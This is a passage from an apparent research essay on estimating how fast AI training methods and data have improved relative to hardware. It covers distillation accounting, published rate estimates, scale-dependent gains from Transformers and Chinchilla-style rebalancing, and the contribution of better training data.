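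When the exponents differ, forecasters can no longer separate the effects of hardware and methods. Suppose a developer already uses the method with the exponent of 0.06, and cheaper chips let it double its compute. The old method would need C^1.2 FLOP to match a run of C FLOP with the new method, so the developer's effective compute rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.3. Someone calculating a residual would attribute a factor of 2 to compute and the remaining 1.15 to better methods, even though the developer's method did not change.

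Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

so better methods help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Let A be 1,000 and T be 100, in arbitrary units, which makes capability 10,000. Raising A to 2,000 changes nothing. Doubling T to 200 raises capability to 40,000. The usual calculation, capability divided by compute, would show the efficiency of methods doubling from 100 to 200, when in fact only the amount of compute has changed. If compute then stopped growing, this apparent progress in methods would stop too.

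### Compute saved and compute needed to catch up

If the gain from a new method varies with scale, the multiple at a given compute budget also depends on which method the budget is applied to. In the invented example, the new method needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach the loss that the old method reaches with 10¹⁸, a 1,000-fold saving. With the full 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method reaches a lower loss, and the old method would need about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to match it, which is 4,000 times as much.

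Both numbers are correct. f(C) starts from the old method's budget and gives the compute saved. The four-step procedure starts from the new method's budget and gives the extra compute the old method needs to catch up, which is C^(1/5) in this example.

| Budget, C (FLOP) | Compute saved | Extra compute to catch up | Chip with twice the FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 100× | 250× | 2× |
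| 10¹⁸ | 1,000× | 4,000× | 2× |
| 10²⁴ | 10,000× | 63,000× | 2× |

Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid but warn against comparing numbers based on different definitions. A developer who wants an existing capability more cheaply needs to know the compute saved, while a forecaster who wants to know how far a new model is ahead of the old trend needs the other figure. If compute grows fourfold a year, the difference between 1,000 and 4,000 is a year of growth. The two definitions always agree for a chip, or for any method with a constant multiplier.

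### Distillation from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from detailed answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took about 10 times as much compute to train as Orca, so they put the compute gain from distillation at about 10 times. This figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

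Including the teacher's compute can turn an apparent gain into a loss. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train. If BERT's training took 100 units, the student took 3, an apparent 33-fold gain. But a developer starting from nothing needs 103 units to produce the student, which is more than BERT alone needs, for a slightly worse model. If one teacher is used to train ten students, the total is 130 units, or 13 per student, and the gain is 7.7-fold. Unlike this gain, a chip's FLOP per dollar does not depend on how many models its owner trains.

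The gain from distillation also disappears at the frontier. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation might produce one nearly as good for 3 × 10²³. Applying the same factor of 33 to a new run of 10²⁵ FLOP would give an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁶, but distillation cannot reach the performance expected from that much compute because no teacher that good exists. A chip with 33 times the FLOP per dollar would let the developer train a run of that size on the same budget.

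For these reasons, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate. They are hard to identify because labs often do not disclose how they trained a model. Even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have been trained partly by distillation from GPT-4.5. Synthetic data causes a similar problem because a model's compute total usually excludes the compute used to generate the data.

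RLHF has a milder form of the problem, since the reward model usually starts as a pre-trained language model. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion. Davidson and colleagues count the compute used to fine-tune the reward model but not the compute used to pre-train it, which is about 4.6 times the compute needed to pre-train the small model on the same number of tokens. Including it would cut any gain measured on the small model by a factor of more than five, unless the developer spread that compute over several models.

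## How fast training methods have improved, compared with hardware

Researchers measure how fast methods improve by making the same conversion for models from different years. Most studies compare the result with Moore's law, which they treat as a doubling every two years, or 1.41× a year. Hardware performance per dollar has grown at about that pace, by 1.32× a year since the early 2010s and 1.49× a year from 2023 to 2025.

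### Older software

In some parts of computing, gains from software were comparable to gains from hardware long before deep learning. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in areas such as chess, factoring and machine learning.

Some of the best records of progress are for solvers, programs that find the best plan satisfying a list of constraints. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reviews this work. On the same hardware, solvers from 2020 were 9 times as fast as those from around 2001 on linear problems, and 50 times as fast on problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Hardware became about 20 times as fast over the same period. Over 19 years, that is 12% a year for software on linear problems, 23% a year on whole-number problems, and 17% a year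 for hardware. Software had improved much faster before then. Between 1988 and 1995, successive versions of one solver, CPLEX, sped up more than 1,000-fold, compared with the 11-fold speedup Moore's law would have given.

Sherry and Thompson surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms and found that between 30% and 43% had improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, while many others had hardly improved.

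In a "time leap" test, researchers ran 2019 programs for a standard logic problem on 1999 hardware, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both pairings solved about the same number of problems, which suggests that software and hardware had contributed equally. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 essay, objects that such tests leave out that researchers found the newer programs by trial and error on ever faster machines, and might never have found them on the old ones. Another commenter cites AlphaGo, for which DeepMind tried something like 17 configurations before one worked. If each had cost twice as much, the company might not have run them all. Measured improvement in methods therefore depends partly on hardware.

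### Image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the best-known early measurement of how fast deep learning training methods improve in 2020. They re-implemented open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, which they expressed as a halving every 16 months, or 1.7× a year. Moore's law gives a hardware improvement of a factor of 11 over the same seven years. All the models learned from the same photographs, so the figure of 44 excludes gains from better data. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses their measurement, plotting it beside a Moore-like baseline of one doubling every two years.

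Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in translation, where a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute. Over that period, the compute needed to match the 2014 model halved about every six months.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results instead of retraining old models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, a 2.5× improvement a year. They attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement in accuracy to better algorithms, 30% to 55% to more compute and 10% to 30% to more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the interval around their halving time as 4 to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× a year. The central estimate is well ahead of hardware, but the slow end of the interval matches Moore's law, so algorithms may have improved no faster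 than hardware.

Dorner (2021) counted the practice steps that reinforcement learning programs needed to reach a given score in video games and simulated robot tasks. The number halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. This rate is harder to compare with hardware progress, because a method can need fewer practice steps and still use more FLOP on each one.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

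The most widely cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The results came from about 200 papers and their own tests of 25 models. They measured how well each model predicted the text, so the study covers only pre-training.

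Their statistical model is a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more useful over time:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

effective data = data × exp(g × years ÷ β)

Here g is the rate at which the data term shrinks each year if the amount of data stays the same. Effective parameters grow in the same way, at a rate of their own. The time in which effective data doubles is

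doubling time = (β ÷ g) × ln 2

For example, if the data term shrinks by about 4% a year (g = 0.04) and β is also 0.04, effective data doubles every 0.69 years, or about 8 months. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so effective compute doubles every 8 months if effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model and chose one that predicted held-out results well. In the preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the NeurIPS version, the estimate from the preferred model is 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The abstract of that version keeps the headline figure of about 8 months but gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is close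 to the range across all the model versions tested.

A halving every 8 months is a 2.8× improvement a year. The preprint's interval, rounded to 5 to 14 months, corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year, and the conference abstract's interval corresponds to 1.5× to 64×. Epoch AI has since reported that researcher Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, which did not change the numbers much. It now estimates 3× a year with the wider interval, which it attributes to updated data. Ho and colleagues doubt the very fast end of the range.

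The central estimate, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies that methods improved by a factor of about 22,000. Over the same nine years, Moore's law gives a factor of 23, and performance per dollar growing at 32% a year gives 12. Methods therefore improved much faster than hardware. They still contributed less than the growth in training compute, which rose about a million-fold, mostly because developers' budgets grew and only in small part because chips got cheaper. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to better methods.

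The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No later model in the data matched an earlier one using even 10,000 times less compute. The estimate also includes gains from better data.

### What happens if laboratories have different methods

The statistical model treats the quality of methods as depending only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho has since acknowledged that this is clearly false. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill shows how this assumption can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

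If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit will attribute to data some of the improvement that came from methods, so β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. But a company with much better methods might be able to lead the field with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more. Data will then look less useful than it is, so β will be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

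Some evidence supports the second case. β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. In the example above, using 0.37 lengthens the doubling time for effective data from 8 months to 6.4 years. If the whole published rate is too high by the same factor of about nine, the compute needed for a given performance halved only every six years, and methods improved more slowly than hardware.

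Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated data in which the true rate of improvement in methods was 45% a year. Fitting the simulated data gave 93% a year when better methods tended to go with less data (a correlation of −0.5), and 16.5% when they tended to go with more data (a correlation of +0.5). These figures depend on how much methods vary between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

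Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences in methods between developers. They related the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. Methods that all developers shared improved by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

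The differences between developers were larger than this. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

The rate of 3.5× is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which makes an error of a factor of nine less likely. But the calculation removes only lasting differences between companies, so its result is still biased if a company trains its largest models when its own methods are unusually good or bad.

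### Estimates that include some post-training

Two estimates from December 2025 use the benchmark scores of finished models, which reflect post-training as well as pre-training. They represent the two main ways of estimating a rate of improvement from published models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a statistical model. Models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. The paper links 38 of them by assuming that

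score = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−s × (capability − difficulty))]

where s measures how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models puts all the models on one scale, although they did not all take the same tests.

The paper then converts capability into compute with the formula from the previous section. Among the most capable models, the part of capability that compute does not explain rose by 0.297 a year, and k, the benefit of extra compute, averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

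exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Depending on which Llama generation supplies k, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50×. For the models with the most efficient methods at each date, as opposed to the most capable models, the central estimate is 9× a year. Both figures include better data but leave out models known to be distilled.

The other approach requires no formula for how compute affects performance. A researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that took less compute to train than any earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a line through these models. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress.

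In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied this method to models released from March 2023 to September 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages 10 benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The median rate was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the scores with better data was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Both figures include gains from better training data and distillation.

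The individual lines vary enormously:

| Score on the index | Record-setting models | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |

At a score of 45, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score; as Scher points out, nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement.

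The method keeps only the models that used the least compute, so it is likely to include models whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because a couple of compute figures were wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar analysis, with a median of about 10× a year and a range from 2× to 400×, and describes it as quite unreliable.

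The high rates do not depend only on outliers, however. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. A direct comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family also gives a high rate. The newer model came out seven and a half months after the older one and did better with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of around 40× a year.

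Scher predicted that the compute needed for one high benchmark score would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A commenter who considered the method unreliable still predicted a 13-fold fall. The commenter expected even that to overstate real progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and reasoning models use more compute each time they answer a question.

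Hardware performance per dollar improved by 1.49× a year during this period. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that training methods improved by 6× a year, which would match a year of hardware progress in under three months. At Scher's estimate of 16× a year, this would take less than two months.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's figures measure catching up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods improve the most capable models, beyond the gains from extra compute. In the conversion described earlier, catching up corresponds to the compute a new method saves, and frontier progress corresponds to the extra compute an older method would need to match it.

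Developers who are catching up have an advantage because they can train on the output of the model they want to match, they know that the capability is possible, and they may know something about how the first developer achieved it. On the other hand, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, even a modest improvement in methods there is worth a large multiple of compute. Scher does not know how strong this effect is on practical tasks.

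Catching up is also much easier to measure, since it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates for existing models. To measure progress at the frontier since 2012, someone would have to train a 2012 design with today's compute. Researchers instead train small versions of the old design and extrapolate.

Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers are included. In the same data, the best models improved mainly because their training compute grew about 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute.

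*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes more of the progress at the frontier to methods. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and the paper estimates that it would have risen by about 0.3 units a year without growth in compute. The disagreement may be partly due to the period covered, because the best model in Mertens and colleagues' data is GPT-4.5, which GPT-5 later surpassed with less training compute.

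A rate of 16× to 60× a year may therefore be a reasonable guide to how soon a smaller company could match today's best model. A forecaster who multiplies a leading developer's compute by the same figure assumes that the leader can improve as fast as those who copy it.

### Estimates from 2026

More recent work has not narrowed the spread of estimates. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×, and notes that published figures differ by an order of magnitude. The estimate Tadepalli relies on most is for running models, not training them. It uses the prices of open models to infer how fast the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen. After subtracting hardware gains, the rate is 3.2× a year.

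In Epoch AI's February post on software progress, Ho guesses that the rate is 10× a year when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The post also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but did substantially worse on a general knowledge test. That comparison gives a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

Many forecasts still use the older figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2× to 6× a year for improvements in methods, from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for spending and 3× for methods, and rounds the result down to 10× a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 45% of that growth, spending for 38% and hardware for 17%.

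| What researchers measured | Years | Methods, per year | Range | Hardware, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given | 1.3× |
| Image recognition, statistical model | up to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× | 1.3× |
| Predicting text, statistical model | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× | 1.3× |
| MMLU-Pro, methods shared by all developers | 2022–2025 | 3.5× | not given | 1.5× |
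| 38 linked benchmarks | up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 1.3–1.5× |
| Catching up on a 10-benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× (for the next year) | 1.5× |

All the central estimates exceed the hardware trend, but they do not show that progress has accelerated, because they measure different things and the later ones include more post-training and distillation. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace within their own data. They found a pronounced speed-up after the start of 2017 but little difference at other dates, and they had too few models to detect a small change.

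The price of using AI models has fallen faster than most of these rates. In *The plunging price of thought*, from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had dropped 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of computing ever fell. This drop reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods, and is weak evidence of how much compute training takes.

### Why there is no rate for post-training alone

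Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable rate of improvement. The main public figure is 3× a year, from Anthropic's safety policy. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the individual techniques they studied improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 times on some maths and science tests. Calculating a rate of progress would also require knowing how often developers find new techniques and how well those techniques work together.

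Comparing published rates does not show how much post-training contributes. If pre-training methods improve by 3× a year and the linked benchmarks show 6×, the remaining factor of 2 is not necessarily due to post-training, because the two studies cover different years and tests, and the uncertainty in either rate is much larger than a factor of 2.

The estimates that include post-training also leave out most of the compute it uses. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pre-training, because he assumed that post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models. That may have been true of most models up to 2025, but the assumption becomes less safe as post-training grows. If post-training rises from 5% of a model's pre-training compute to 100% over two years, total compute grows 1.9 times as much as the recorded figure. A researcher who uses the recorded figure would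 then overstate progress in methods by a factor of 1.38 a year, which is about as large as a year of progress in hardware.

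## Where the measured gains came from

Hardware has improved over many generations of chips, each somewhat better than the last for both small and large training runs. Forecasters who treat training methods like hardware assume that methods improve in the same way, through a steady stream of inventions.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. But their designs are not that different. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters on each token and has newer forms of attention and newer ways of representing word order, but it is hard to see how these changes could make it a million times more efficient.

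Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the measured gain comes from a couple of inventions that become more valuable as compute grows. Others argue that most of it comes from better training data.

### Taking a Transformer apart

To find out how much compute individual inventions save, Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

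| Component | Change from older to newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | moved from after each step to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | from SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Representation of word order | from sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple operation applied within each layer | from GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
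| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | various | under 1.05× |

These gains are modest, and they overlap. Reversing four improvements at once, without changing the optimiser, gave a factor of 1.33, which is smaller than the factor for reversing the change in normalisation alone. Moving from an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, to a modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains together gives 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report much larger gains for it than later comparisons do.

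They did not test everything. From other studies, they took a gain of about 2× for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is then

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This figure is probably too high because it multiplies gains that may overlap. It is still below the 22,000× estimated from published models by a factor of about 290.

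### A gain that grows with compute

All of these measurements come from runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP. To see what happens in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, the largest with between 20 and 30 million parameters. They then fitted a scaling law to each design:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

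Setting the two losses equal, as in the invented example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, shows that the Transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or C^0.388, where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by 10^0.388, or about 2.4. Seven such increases multiply it by about 500, which would turn an advantage of 7.9× into several thousand.

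Replacing the Transformer's older components with newer ones shifts the curve but hardly changes its slope. The exponent was 0.089 with the older components, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose value depends on scale, a new way of dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and text at a similar rate, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. With 100 times the compute, a developer following the older rule would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, while one following the newer rule would train a model about 8 times as large on about 12 times as much text.

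Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this rebalancing from a published formula for the loss, without training any models. The benefit grows with compute, from about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP. It is 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

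The table below lists the estimated gains since 2012 at the 2023 budget. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

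The total corresponds to 2.1× a year, compared with 2.8× a year in the study that produced the 22,000× figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions or errors in their own exponents could account for the remaining 6.5× gap.

If two changes in eleven years account for 88% of the progress, a smooth annual rate describes the pace of invention poorly. Progress may have become uneven again recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A larger training run also lowers the loss, so the figures alone do not show that OpenAI found a better method.

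### Progress for small and large developers

If the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, methods have improved at different speeds for different developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress in methods may have been worth only about 20×. That is slower than Moore's law, which gives 32× over ten years, but slightly faster than growth in hardware performance per dollar, which at about 32% a year gives 16×.

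A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is tiny by current standards, and an H100 could finish it in about ten seconds at peak speed. But the result shows that whether methods or chips have improved faster depends on the scale of training. A new chip with twice the FLOP per dollar doubles the compute that a student or a large company can buy with the same budget, while the switch from LSTMs to Transformers improved compute efficiency by a single-digit factor at the student's scale and by hundreds of times at the company's.

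Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the same study to separate out the effect of growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, methods improved 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs grew at the historical pace. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the improvement would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it from the Transformer.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

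The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted curve by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope becomes a very large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the 0.026 difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the slope without keeping any measured point fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second range is less informative because the altered curves no longer fit the experiments, but even the first covers nearly two orders of magnitude.

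An earlier version of the study estimated the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure, and much of the commentary quotes numbers from that version.

The LSTM curve is less reliable than the Transformer curve because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, LSTMs might improve faster with compute than they did in these experiments, which would reduce the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues did try adding a second layer, but it made the LSTM worse at every size they tested.

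Earlier studies give mixed support. A 2021 study found that Transformers also gained more from scale than LSTMs in modelling speech. A 2022 study of machine translation found little difference in scaling between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids, although it varied the amount of data, not total compute.

The qualitative conclusion is more certain than the exact number, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

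### Choosing a baseline

The baseline affects the rate of progress as well as the total. In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token appeared to improve by about 63% a year against an LSTM, and not at all against a dense Transformer. The exponent of 0.388 explains the first figure. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the advantage over the LSTM grows by

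3.5^0.388 ≈ 1.63

each year, although the method has not changed.

The measured gain from one chip to the next does not depend on which older chip both are compared with. If this year's chip is 40% better than last year's, it is 40% better whether the older chip is from 2012 or 2022.

The figure of zero assumes that using only some parameters gives a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains, which also grew with compute: an estimated 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. If they are right, the method would appear to improve even against a dense Transformer, and the study by Gundlach and colleagues understates how much of past progress depended on scale.

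Forecasters can avoid most of the distortion by comparing each year's methods with those of the year before. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain is about 3.3×. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×.

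In this example, growing compute inflates the measured gain by a third, much less than it does when the baseline is a design from 2012. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods with recent ones, and urges them to publish both figures. The published historical trends, by contrast, cover a decade that includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

### Better data

Most measurements of progress in training methods also include the effect of better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has contributed much more than new algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks in the benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random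 web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

Millidge also points to spending on labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently most of it from large AI developers. This shows that developers value the data, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge admits that the essay lacks detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change matters more.

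Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public text dataset. The first dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, comes from much broader web scrapes, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

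Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and data, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing loss on one set of text would favour models trained on similar text.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data produced a 12.0× gain over the six years, or 1.51× a year, and better recipes produced a 3.7× gain, or 1.24× a year. Moore's law gives 1.41× a year, so in this experiment the recipes, which are closest to what people usually mean by algorithms, improved more slowly than hardware.

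Data and recipes together improved by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×, which overstates the total about threefold because the gains overlap here as well. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But additive effects on scores don't imply that the compute gains multiply.

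The combined rate of 1.57× a year is only slightly faster than hardware improvement and well below the usual 3×. Patel and Han give several reasons why it may be too low. Their runs were too small to benefit from improvements that matter mainly at scale. They left out synthetic and expert-written data, and did only limited tuning of the recipes. The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because much of its content does not help with the everyday multiple-choice questions in the benchmark.

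A multiple of compute may also be the wrong measure of what the recipes achieved. Patel and Han suggest that much work on model design helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because it kept training stable and memory use manageable. Experiments with small models cannot detect this benefit, because small models rarely have these problems.

### Does better data still help at scale?

Small experiments may also overstate the value of better data. A small model benefits from careful selection because it can learn only a limited amount, but a large training run needs far more text than strict filters leave. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports an early example from models trained on images and captions. Filtered data gave better results in short runs, but unfiltered data was better beyond 450 million training iterations. The filter had kept only about 10% of the data, so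 by then the model had seen each remaining example about 32 times and was learning less from each repetition.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same pattern in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, each keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as necessary. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on the versions from the four looser filters than on the unfiltered text, and showed no sign that longer training would change this. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Large models even benefited from additional documents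 with their words in random order.

The multiplier for filtering shrinks as compute grows, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases. If both patterns continue, results from a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP overstate how much data contributes in the largest models and understate how much model design does, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 does not apply to those models.

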